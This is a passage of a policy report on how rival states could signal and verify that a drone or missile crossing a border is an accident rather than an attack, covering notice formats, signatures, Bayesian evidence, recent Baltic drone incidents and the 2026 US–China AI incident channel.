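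The signal also shows the other side that an expensive machine is out of control. In December 2016, the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines and kept it for five days. The 2014 US–China rules of behaviour forbid boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent, but according to Shugart, their definitions appear to leave out uncrewed warships. A navy has little reason to signal that it has lost control of a boat if its rival can then tow the boat away. Drafters who want navies to use the signal should therefore include a promise that each side will return whatever it recovers.

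An attacker could falsely switch on the warning signal to gain a few minutes, and a hijacker could keep it off. Outsiders can also send false signals from elsewhere. In June 2021, AIS ship-tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both moored in Odesa.

The protocol can reduce the reward for cheating by letting the officer shoot at a drone even when it is flashing its light. An attacker then gains little by flashing the light and becomes easier to hit. The signal only prompts the officer to call the other side.

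### Who sends the message, and to whom

A state that sends the warning through normal diplomatic channels will send it too late. The operators would tell their commander, who would tell the defence ministry, which would consult the foreign ministry, which would contact an ambassador. At each step, someone would also have to decide whether to admit that the state had lost control of an armed aircraft.

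The duty officer at the drone unit's headquarters should have standing orders to send the first notice without asking anyone. An officer who has to use his own judgement will probably wait to see if the problem goes away. The notice should go to the command centre that controls the other side's air defence in that sector, because only that centre can reach the crew in time. The same notice, with the same serial number, should also go from one defence ministry to the other, since the ministries will have to deal with whatever happens next.

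Local lines of this kind already exist. Indian and Chinese commanders have hotlines at several points along their border, and the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations have had a line since the 1970s. Risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow have also exchanged notices about missile launches and arms control in agreed formats since 1988. If both sides already know that field 5, for example, means armament, nobody has to translate improvised prose during an emergency.

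The owner should send a short alert within a minute of seeing that the fallback has failed, saying whose drone it is, where it is, and that nobody ordered it to go there. A full notice can follow two or three minutes later, with updates at fixed intervals even when there is nothing new, because silence after the first alert would make the officer on the other side wonder what had changed.

### A sample notice

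In the mountain case, suppose the operators lost contact at 02:06, when the drone was 12 kilometres short of the line. It should have turned by 02:08, and it will cross the line at 02:10. The owner sends the short alert at 02:08 and this full notice at 02:10.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Serial number and time | Notice 14, second message, 02:10 border time |
| 2. Event | We lost control of one aircraft at 02:06. Nobody ordered it to cross the line. Cause unknown. |
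| 3. System type | Propeller-driven patrol drone, wingspan 12 metres, no crew |
| 4. Last position and movement | Crossing the line at marker 31, heading due east, 180 km/h, 5,500 metres above sea level |
| 5. Armament | Two air-to-ground missiles. Assume that both are live. |
| 6. Fallback setting | Disarm, turn west within two minutes and fly home. It has not turned. Assume that the fallback has failed. |
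| 7. Remaining endurance | Up to four hours |
| 8. Other units of this type | Three in the air. All are answering, and we have ordered them home. |
| 9. What we are doing | Trying a second radio link. We are not sending fighters. |
| 10. What we request | Do not jam the drone while we try to turn it. If you need to shoot it down, do so. |
| 11. Next message | 02:13, or at once if it turns |

The border time in field 1 follows a clock that both sides have agreed to use. Indian and Chinese time differ by two and a half hours, so either side could easily misread a warning given in the other's local time.

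Some entries are uncomfortable for the owner. In field 6, the owner admits a second failure after the first, and a nervous official might prefer to write that the drone "should return shortly". That wording would be dangerous because it could persuade the officer to wait. In field 5, the owner tells the officer to assume the drone is still armed, because the owner can't confirm over a dead link that it has disarmed.

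Field 8 covers possible common-mode failures. If a second drone crossed the line after the owner had reported only one, the officer would have good reason to distrust the first notice. The form leaves out the drone's radio frequencies, software version and exact model, which the officer doesn't need when deciding what to do.

### Proving who sent it

A false message could cause a crisis or prolong one. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a caller who claimed to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, and India later said its minister had not made the call. The caller did not use AI, but in 2025 someone used it to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in voice and text messages to officials, including three foreign ministers.

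Recognising a familiar voice is therefore no longer a reasonable safeguard, so the main notice should be text with a digital signature. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a string of characters from the message, and the receiver's device checks the string with a matching key that the two sides exchanged earlier in person. If someone alters even one digit of the drone's position, the check fails. An attacker could still record a real notice and resend it a week later, so each notice needs a time and a serial number.

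A phone call can follow for questions. Each side would call back on a number agreed beforehand, and the speakers would read single-use code words from sealed cards so that an attacker couldn't impersonate them with a cloned voice alone.

A valid signature shows which device signed the notice, but the contents may still be untrue. An intruder who has taken over the drone and also reached the owner's messaging system could send a signed notice that the drone was on a harmless exercise. The owner should keep the signing device on a separate network from the one that controls the drones, and require two people to approve any notice that withdraws an earlier warning.

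The officer also needs a rule for a warning that fails the check. He shouldn't throw it away, because a tired clerk may have used yesterday's code card. He should call back on the agreed number and, until someone there confirms the warning, act as he would have without it.

### How much time there is

The time available for a warning, in minutes, is 60 × *d* / *v*, where *d* is the distance in kilometres and *v* is the speed in kilometres per hour. A drone flying at 200 km/h covers 50 kilometres in 15 minutes.

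Warning the other side can take up much of the time available. Suppose the operators wait two minutes in case the link comes back. Filling in and approving the short alert, connecting and checking the signature, and reading the alert then take one minute each. The other side's command centre needs two more minutes to reach the right crew. The total is seven minutes, assuming everyone is awake and the line works. If the crew needs three more minutes to decide what to do, the process has to start at least ten minutes before the weapon arrives.

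| Weapon | Time to cover 50 km | Left after a seven-minute notice | Distance covered in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 200 km/h | 15 minutes | 8 minutes | 33 km |
| Missile at 800 km/h | 3 minutes 45 seconds | None | 133 km |
| Uncrewed boat at 30 knots (56 km/h) | 54 minutes | 47 minutes | 9 km |

The last column suggests that travel time to the line would be a better threshold for calls than a fixed distance. A rule that requires a call within 20 kilometres of the line allows more than 20 minutes' warning for the boat but only 90 seconds for the missile. A threshold of ten minutes from the line would treat them alike. For the mountain drone, which flies at 180 km/h, that means calling at 30 kilometres instead of 20, so duty officers would have to accept somewhat more false alarms.

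The owner can shorten the process by having the drone's control station send the first alert automatically as soon as the conditions are met. That removes the minute for filling in and approving the alert and, if the line is always open, most of the minute for connecting. But an automatic alert is only as reliable as the control station, and an intruder there could trigger one at will. A sensible compromise is to label the alert as automatic and have a person confirm or correct it within two minutes.

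None of this gives much warning of a missile. If the people who launched it by accident notice at once, they can skip the two-minute wait, but the other side will probably still have too little time to take shelter or intercept it. The call is still worth making, because after the missile lands, the affected state has to decide whether more are coming and whether to retaliate, and a message that the launch was an accident can affect both decisions.

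### The hotline of 1963

Real channels have often been far slower than seven minutes. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened at the end of August. It was a teleprinter line, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated the text, which reduced the risk of mishearing.

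One early use of the hotline was close to what a crisis protocol needs. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. When the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate, and asked the Soviet government to inform the relevant parties. The Soviet premier replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Johnson still controlled the aircraft, however, and it is harder for a government to admit that it has lost control of one.

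Hotlines between leaders may be getting less dependable. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust the hotlines built after 1962, given how new technologies affect communication in a crisis.

### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had hotlines for decades, but on several occasions Beijing has not used them. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan.

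A separate line links the US and Chinese defence ministries. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States. Even when both sides are willing to talk, a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. A drone flying at 200 km/h with enough fuel would cover 9,600 kilometres in that time.

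Broken equipment doesn't explain this record. Shugart argues that Beijing treats the lines as a reward for American behaviour it considers less hostile, whereas Washington thinks they are most useful when relations are at their worst. Shugart also argues that Chinese officials deliberately make encounters seem risky to discourage American operations near China. If that is right, an efficient way to calm incidents is partly against their interest. The argument applies less well to a Chinese drone that is out of control, since Beijing would then need someone to answer its call.

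Relations had improved by July 2026. That month, Alvaro Smith, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, said that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" and that the Pentagon was repairing a once-broken channel (Robson, Stars and Stripes). Good relations make it easier to set up a line, but they don't show whether anyone will answer it when relations are bad.

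### India's accidental missile launch in 2022

On 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, during maintenance. Pakistan's air force detected it over India at 6:43 p.m. Pakistani time. The missile first flew towards an Indian test range, then turned and crossed the border. It hit the ground near Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, less than seven minutes after it was detected. It had spent under four minutes in Pakistani airspace. It carried no live warhead, and nobody died.

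Pakistan's military described the flight at a press conference on the evening of 10 March. India first acknowledged the launch publicly on 11 March, about two days after it happened. In a short statement, it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and announced an inquiry.

India's statement omitted much of the information listed in the sample notice, including the missile's name, where it had come from and why it had turned towards Pakistan. Pakistan asked publicly whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, if so why it had not worked, and why India had not told Pakistan immediately. The two countries had a hotline between their military operations directorates, so India had a direct way to contact Pakistan.

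India had no clear duty to call Pakistan when it accidentally launched a BrahMos missile into Pakistani territory in 2022. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to give each other advance notice of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and this wasn't a test. A 2007 agreement requires notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, but the missile wasn't a nuclear weapon. A protocol that listed accidental missile launches among the events requiring a call would have covered this launch.

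The explanation also changed in August 2022, when the Indian Air Force announced that an inquiry had found officers had departed from standard procedures. The government dismissed three of them. A prompt notice could not have included this finding, but it would have been enough to report that one missile had launched by accident, that it had no live warhead and that no others would follow. The unit could have sent that within a minute, while the missile was still in the air.

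Pakistan's restraint is encouraging, but the two countries were not close to war that week. During a crisis, two days of silence about a missile would have been much harder to excuse.

### CATALINK

A hotline can also fail if someone cuts, jams or hacks it. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American research organisation that published Murphy's work, has proposed CATALINK to address this danger. This global network is meant to keep working when ordinary communications fail, so that leaders can stop a conflict from starting or growing.

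Each user would have a small terminal that encrypts and signs short text messages and checks those that arrive. It would have few functions, to give an intruder fewer ways in. The design would be open, so a government could inspect it or build its own terminal instead of trusting one from a rival. A separate network would carry the messages over whatever satellite, radio or cable routes still worked, relaying them from point to point around any breaks. Because the terminals encrypt and sign the messages, the owner of a relay point could block a message but not read or forge it.

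The proposal is mainly for leaders of states with nuclear weapons. To deal with a stray drone, sector command centres would need terminals too, which would mean more people handling them, more chances for error and more keys to protect. A simple text terminal would still suit a standard notice well, since the form above fits in a short message.

CATALINK would help with a cut cable or a forged message. It would have made no difference in 1999 or 2001, because nobody answered the calls.

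### The US–China incident channel of 2026

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, the summit between Trump and Xi in Washington five days later seemed to end without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced one late that night.

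The two governments described the deal in slightly different words. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says the two sides set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) promises a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next meeting by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

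"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text still calls the technology AI. The difference may only be stylistic, but a duty officer might reasonably hesitate over whether a patrol drone with a cheap onboard computer counts as super intelligence, and neither passage defines an incident.

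Bessent returned to the subject in prepared remarks in New York on 10 November. He said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

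That meeting took place on 19 November. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but the readout doesn't mention the incident channel. Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

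As far as public records show, neither government had announced by early December that the channel was open. Preparations may be further along, since officials often settle phone numbers and procedures in private.

### Whether the channel covers weapons

The published wording neither includes weapons nor rules them out, but most of the context suggests the negotiators were not thinking of them. The Treasury led the American side of the talks, and Bessent spoke about testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the channel as covering serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models, though this is a brief news item, not an official definition. The Chinese text deals with military crises in a separate paragraph, where the two militaries promise to conclude their memorandum on crisis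 communication "as soon as possible".

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses a broader definition of an incident, which includes attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The mountain drone would easily fit that definition, whether it was faulty or hacked. But NIST, the US standards agency, is a civilian body working on guidance for organisations that build and use AI, and the negotiators don't have to adopt its definition.

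Karson and Koh had proposed a channel of this sort after the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May. Their definition of an incident includes malfunction, compromise, misuse and unexpected behaviour, if the event endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A single drone might not need such a response until it had started a battle. They would also handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, which makes sense for a stolen AI model but is hard to apply to a drone whose owner doesn't yet know whether a state has interfered with it.

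Neither readout names the people who would answer. Karson and Koh recommend civilians, because military lines are the first to be disrupted when relations worsen. One option they describe pairs the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, with China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator. The defence line's record supports their recommendation. But if a drone were already in flight, a diplomat in Beijing would have to find the right air-defence sector and persuade its commander, and the drone would probably arrive before that happened. Local commands could reasonably exchange the first notice directly, with civilians running a back-up line between the capitals.

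Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Lonergan points out that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and is best understood as a confidence-building measure. Karson and Koh want notification to be voluntary, which makes the channel easier to agree on. But without a duty to notify like the one from 1971, the air-defence officer can't infer anything from not getting a call.

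The military memorandum would be a more natural place for a clause on stray weapons, since the people who sign it also command the air defences. It could use the AI channel as a back-up and set the ten-minute threshold and the notice form in an annex. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

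## Showing that it was a failure and not an attack

By 02:11 the air-defence officer has a signed notice that the neighbour has lost control of its drone. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same notice to create a few minutes of doubt, which might let the drone reach the artillery.

### Why the claim alone proves little

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Evidence supports a belief more strongly if it would be common when the belief is true and rare when the belief is false. The numbers below are assumptions chosen only to show how the rule works.

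Suppose that before the notice arrives, the officer's commanders put the chance of a failure at 30% and the chance of an attack at 70%. In 1,000 nights like this one, they would expect 300 failures and 700 attacks. Every owner whose drone has failed says so, but 90% of attackers also claim a failure, which adds 630 false claims. The commanders would therefore hear the claim on 930 nights, and it would be true on 300 of them:

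300 / (300 + 630) ≈ 0.32

Their belief in a failure has risen only from 30% to about 32%. Now suppose the claim comes with evidence that every honest owner could supply but only 10% of attackers could fake. Seventy attackers would then produce it, and the belief rises to about 81%:

300 / (300 + 70) ≈ 0.81

| Belief in failure beforehand | Honest owners who could supply the evidence | Attackers who could fake it | Belief in failure afterwards |
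|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |

In the third row, half the honest owners can't supply the evidence, perhaps because the drone's recorder has failed too. An owner who lacks it then looks worse than before, since the belief that the drone failed drops to about 19%. A protocol should therefore ask for evidence that nearly every honest owner could produce.

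The last row is closer to a real crisis, in which commanders already expect an attack. After seeing one piece of good evidence for a failure, they would still think an attack about twice as likely. A second, equally good piece would raise their belief in a failure to about 84%, but only if faking one piece made it no easier to fake the other. A state that can forge a drone's flight data can probably forge its maintenance records as well.

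The officer can also consider the scale of the attack, which is evidence that doesn't come from the owner. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported a handful of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false partly because a real first strike would have involved far more. Similarly, a state would be unlikely to start a war with a single slow drone. It might more plausibly use one to destroy a single artillery position, so scale is weaker evidence of a failure on the mountain border.

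Even if a malfunction is 81% likely, there is almost a one-in-five chance that the drone is attacking, so the officer should still shoot it down if it comes within range of the artillery. The evidence matters more to his superiors, who have to decide whether to strike the drone's base as well.

### What makes evidence hard to fake

International relations scholars have long studied how a state can get a rival to believe what it says. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this work to how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its future AI. They discuss costly signals, actions that convey information or change a state's incentives because they have some downside for that state. For a stray weapon, a useful signal has a much larger downside for an attacker than for an honest owner. For example, an attacker that helped the other side shoot down its drone would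 defeat its own attack, while an honest owner would lose only an aircraft that it had probably lost anyway.

Patell and Guest point out that a signal can fail if the gains from cheating are large enough. An aggressive government might sacrifice one drone to make its neighbour relax, then attack with missiles an hour later. Intentions can also change. An owner that reports a genuine failure at 02:08 may see by 03:00 that the neighbour's radars have all turned towards the wrong valley, and decide to attack. Evidence about the drone can't rule out either possibility.

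Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, identifies a problem specific to software: it is hard to signal that a failure is an accident. An outsider can photograph a snapped cable but can't tell by looking whether a drone has faulty code or hostile orders. Horowitz again proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, under which states that had accepted the risk of accidents beforehand would have some incentive to notify one another. He expects this to work best in peacetime and doesn't specify what evidence should accompany a notice.

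Horowitz also warns that an owner that explains its failures may reveal what its weapons can do, or help a rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective. Measures would be easiest to share if they improved safety without improving performance, as permissive action links did by preventing anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. Horowitz concedes that the technical equivalent for AI isn't clear. Some of the evidence below comes fairly close to one.

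### Six kinds of evidence

The times in this table are rough estimates for the mountain case, and they assume that the owner's officers already have permission to release the material.

| Evidence | What it gives away | When it could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's position, and help in destroying it | How well the owner tracks its drones, and perhaps a weakness that others share | Within minutes |
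| Standing down similar drones | How many are flying, and a gap in the owner's patrols | Minutes for drones that still answer; hours for the rest |
| A mission file sealed before take-off | Nothing until the owner opens it, then one night's route and settings | Within minutes |
| Signed flight data | How good the sensors are and how the radio link fails | Minutes for data sent before the link broke; days for data in the wreck |
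| Access to wreckage | Potentially everything on board | Hours for the drone's make; months for the cause |
| A joint or third-party investigation | Software, designs and procedures, unless neutral experts keep them | Months |

If the owner reports a position that the officer can already see on radar, it proves nothing. The report is stronger evidence if it reveals something he would have missed. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, says in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) that the country's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. An owner that pointed out a second stray drone flying up a valley at 80 metres would be giving up any advantage of surprise. The most convincing help would be to steer the drone into the open or trigger its self-destruct, but an owner that has lost control can seldom do either.

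The neighbour can verify a stand-down by watching the other patrols turn back. But an owner that fears attack won't want to ground its patrols during a crisis, since the neighbour could exploit the gap. The owner could instead move the drones 50 kilometres back from the line, which keeps them available but would delay any attack they made by almost 17 minutes at 180 km/h.

The owner can seal the mission file with a hash, an ordinary tool of cryptography. Before take-off, the owner writes down the drone's route, fallback and permitted targets, adds random characters so that nobody can guess the contents, and runs the file through a standard program. The program produces the hash, a short string of characters that would change completely if anyone altered a single digit of the file. The owner sends only the hash to the neighbour. After an incident, the owner sends the file too, and the neighbour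 runs it through the same program. If the hashes match, the owner can't have written an innocent plan after the incident.

If each entry had its own hash, the owner could reveal the route and fallback while keeping the target list secret. But the neighbour can't tell whether the drone carried the lodged file, so an attacker could lodge an innocent plan for every patrol and load a different one. Sealed files therefore work better against a government that decides to lie after the incident than against one that planned the lie in advance.

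Flight data can help fill this gap. A sealed recorder in the drone could sign each status message and include the hash of the previous one, so that nobody could later remove or change a message without breaking the chain. The owner would still control the recorder and could feed it false readings, so the most useful check is to compare the data with the neighbour's radar track. If the drone reported that it was over its base while the radar showed it crossing the line, false navigation signals would be a plausible explanation.

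Civil aviation data, which neither side produced, can support that explanation. Public maps mark areas where more than 10% of passing aircraft detected interference in the previous 24 hours, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*. An attacker could choose a night when the maps showed interference, so they are only supporting evidence.

Wreckage can show quickly who built a weapon. When a drone crashed in Latvia on 25 March 2026, Latvian National Armed Forces' *A drone that crashed in Latvia has been identified* (2026) announced the same day that the debris was Ukrainian. But an explosion can destroy that information. Another drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant that morning. According to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026), Estonian prosecutors could not establish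 where it came from after almost seven months, even with help from Ukrainian experts. They found no sign of a deliberate attack and closed the case.

The owner can't control who reaches the wreck first. If it has fallen on the neighbour's side, the secrets inside are probably lost already, and the owner gives up little more by confirming serial numbers or helping to read the memory. The neighbour could make cooperation easier to accept by promising to return the wreck after a joint examination.

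Joint investigations need agreement in advance. Pakistan asked for one after India accidentally launched a missile in 2022, but India relied on its own inquiry. In Estonia, the obstacle was a breakdown in legal cooperation with Russia. ComplexDiscovery reports that after a drone crashed in Tartu County in August 2025, investigators had wreckage, traces of explosive and residents' recordings of the flight. The evidence indicated that the drone was Ukrainian and that Estonia was not its target, but it did not show whose actions had brought it there. Prosecutors would have needed Russia's legal assistance to go further, and they closed the case after about four months.

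A protocol could name neutral experts in advance and limit what they may publish. The experts could examine the software in the owner's laboratory and report only whether the fault was real and whether other drones had it. Their findings would come far too late to help the officer, but could affect whether the neighbour believes the next notice. The neighbour would also have more reason to distrust an owner that refused the examination.

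### When someone has hacked the weapon

Hacking makes all this harder because the owner may not know what happened. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Polish and NATO leaders said the next day that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Ukraine's president, relying on his commanders' reports, said he had no doubt that it was not Ukrainian. Hacking apparently wasn't involved, but the case shows how an owner can be sincerely wrong about its own weapon. An intruder who hides well makes that kind of mistake more likely.

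An owner that knows its weapon was hacked may prefer to say nothing. Admitting that someone has hijacked one drone suggests that the others are open to the same method. It also warns the intruder that the owner has noticed, perhaps before engineers know how the intruder got in. Evidence of a hack is therefore more sensitive than evidence of a broken part, and more useful to a rival.

Owners also have a reason to blame a third party, because a hijacking excuses them more fully than poor engineering does. An owner that attacked deliberately could claim a hijacking just as easily as a malfunction. The protocol could let owners report suspected interference without naming anyone, but require them to share some evidence if they name a state. Otherwise, an unsupported accusation might start another crisis.

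An honest investigation can even make the owner look guiltier. Suppose the neighbour initially puts the chance of an attack at 70%, a fault at 20% and a hijacking by an outsider at 10%. The owner's engineers then prove that nothing on the drone was broken. Ruling out a fault raises the neighbour's estimate of an attack to 70 / (70 + 10), or about 88%. The finding is true and may help everyone in the long run, but an owner that foresees this effect might be tempted to leave the cause unresolved.

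The neighbour knows whether it was jamming that night, but the owner doesn't. If the officer's jammer cut the link and pushed the drone off course, no one can properly explain the incident until his side admits the jamming. The protocol should ask both states to keep records of their jamming near the line, perhaps with hashes lodged in the same way as for the mission files.

### The diverted drones of 2025 and 2026

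Many armed drones have ended up in the wrong country during Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic Sea. Herem said at the start of December 2026 that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 separate days, and that six had fallen in Estonia. According to Herem, the possible causes are mistakes in setting the route, technical errors and Russian air defences, including electronic interference.

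Governments usually offered an explanation within a day or two. Two days after the August 2025 crash, the head of Estonia's security service said that Russian jamming might have diverted a Ukrainian drone, according to LRT's *Suspected Ukrainian drone wreck found in Estonia* (2025). A day after a drone crashed in Lithuania in March 2026, the prime minister confirmed that it was Ukrainian, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Kyiv apologised to Finland within a day of the two crashes on 29 March. One of those drones carried an unexploded warhead, according to Inayatullah's *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead* (2026).

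On 18 October, a drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car. Ukraine apologised the same day, said that Russian electronic warfare may have diverted the drone, and offered to share information, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). Saying "may have" was wise, because a later investigation is less likely to contradict it. But Lithuanian officials said they had delayed some public alerts while the military assessed whether the threat was real, which suggests that nobody in Kyiv had told them where the drone was before it crashed.

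In some cases, no one had anything to explain until the weapon was found. A man in south-eastern Estonia found a drone with a warhead when he went to work on his land. The security service received the report on 10 June 2026, and the find became public on 22 June, according to European Pravda's *Armed drone found in Estonia was likely stray Ukrainian UAV* (2026).

The affected governments mostly believed that Ukraine had not aimed at them. When Ukrainian drones entered Latvia on 7 May and one hit an empty oil tank, Latvia summoned a Russian diplomat to complain. Kaleva's *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat* (2026) reported that Finnish prosecutors closed their cases in September after investigators concluded that the drones came from Ukraine and nobody had aimed them at Finland. *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs* reported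 that the investigators blamed strong interference with satellite navigation, along with the weather.

Herem believed Ukraine for a reason similar to the Bayes calculation. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets in Russia near Estonia, and 39 had crossed the border, most of them for only minutes. If "thousands" meant 4,000, about 1% crossed, which looks much more like a failure rate than a campaign. Nothing in the surviving wreckage had contradicted Ukraine's account. Herem admitted that nobody had a confirmed explanation for one drone that reached Estonia on 11 November through Lithuania and Latvia.

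People can also accept an attribution before the evidence establishes it. Herem's list of Ukrainian drones includes the one that hit the Auvere chimney, although prosecutors had said in October that they could not establish its origin. The attribution is probably right, given what else was flying that night, but it is based on circumstantial evidence rather than on the wreck.

An owner can show that it meant no harm and still have to answer for carelessness. Governments that accepted that a drone had strayed were still unhappy about it. Latvia's defence minister resigned on 10 May after critics asked how drones had flown so far into the country unopposed, and the prime minister resigned three days later. Estonia's foreign and defence ministers publicly told Ukraine that month to control its drones better, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic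 warfare sent it there*.

Russia promoted the rival explanation that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. All three governments denied this, and Meduza found no independent confirmation of it. BECID (2026), a Baltic centre that studies disinformation, attributes part of the story's success to the fact that it spread before verified information could. Two rival states with a protocol would face the same time pressure. They could reduce it by agreeing on a short joint statement within the first hour, even if it confirmed only the time, the place and the fact that both sides were investigating.

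This record is encouraging but a poor guide to how rivals would react. Finland's belief that the drones were strays came almost entirely from its relationship with Ukraine, which had no motive to attack its own supporters. Any attacker would also have apologized, so if Finland was 99% sure before the apology, it would still have been 99% sure afterward.

A closer parallel comes from September 2026, when NATO fighters shot down a Russian Gerbera drone over Lithuania. President Gitanas Nausėda said that Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently knocked it off course (Meduza, *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course*, 2026). Lithuania has strong reasons to distrust Moscow, yet its president publicly gave the less alarming account. It helped that Lithuania could draw on its own and its allies' information instead of relying on Russia's word.

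### Catalytic escalation

Catalytic escalation occurs when an outsider sets two rivals against each other. Cold War strategists worried about a "catalytic war", in which a third country would fire a nuclear weapon and let one superpower blame the other. Hacking a drone would be a far cheaper way to provoke such a conflict. The outsider would not need its own aircraft, and the serial numbers on the wreckage would identify the drone's innocent owner.

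Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said on 10 May that investigations had confirmed that Russia was deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones into NATO countries, and offered help in preventing it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones into Baltic airspace* (2026). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that Russia relies heavily on jamming and false signals because its conventional air defences can't cope with the number of drones. ComplexDiscovery reports that nobody has established whether Russia steers the drones towards NATO on purpose.

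Both explanations fit most of the crashes. A transmitter that protects an oil terminal by feeding drones a false position will send some of them over the border whether or not its operators want that, so investigators can't infer intent from its location or signal strength. Intercepted orders might show intent, but a state that had them would be reluctant to share them. RBC-Ukraine reported in April that Ukraine says it has intelligence confirming deliberate diversion. Other governments have to decide how far to trust that claim.

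An outsider could also frame a state without hacking its weapons. Poland and Lithuania have warned that Russia might stockpile downed Ukrainian drones and use them to stage an attack on a NATO member, according to ComplexDiscovery. Investigators could then correctly identify the manufacturer from the debris and still be wrong about who sent the drones. Investigators should therefore treat a drone's origin and responsibility for its flight as separate findings, as the Estonians did in the 2025 case.

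A register of missing weapons would help two rivals in peacetime. Each state would file hashes of the serial numbers of its lost drones, with the date of each loss. If one of those drones later attacked the other state, the owner could show that it had reported the loss months before. Because losses are sensitive, each state could file them with a neutral party and add dummy entries to hide the total. A state planning an attack could still falsely report a drone lost and use it later, so a register deserves more weight when there are few unexplained losses. The register would not work in a war like Ukraine's, where drones disappear every night.

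A catalytic plot, in which an outsider tries to provoke two rivals into fighting, works only if the rivals act before they share evidence. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former Latvian defence official, says that attributing a drone incident can take several days, during which a government is under domestic pressure to respond. In a scenario reported by ComplexDiscovery, he imagines a diverted drone killing civilians in a school while investigators are still working out whose it was. An outsider who understood this would choose a target that made waiting politically difficult, so the rivals should be more suspicious of an incident that seems designed to make them fight.

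### How people judge accidents involving machines

There seems to be no published experiment in which officials had to decide whether a rival's autonomous weapon had failed or attacked. A few experiments test parts of the question.

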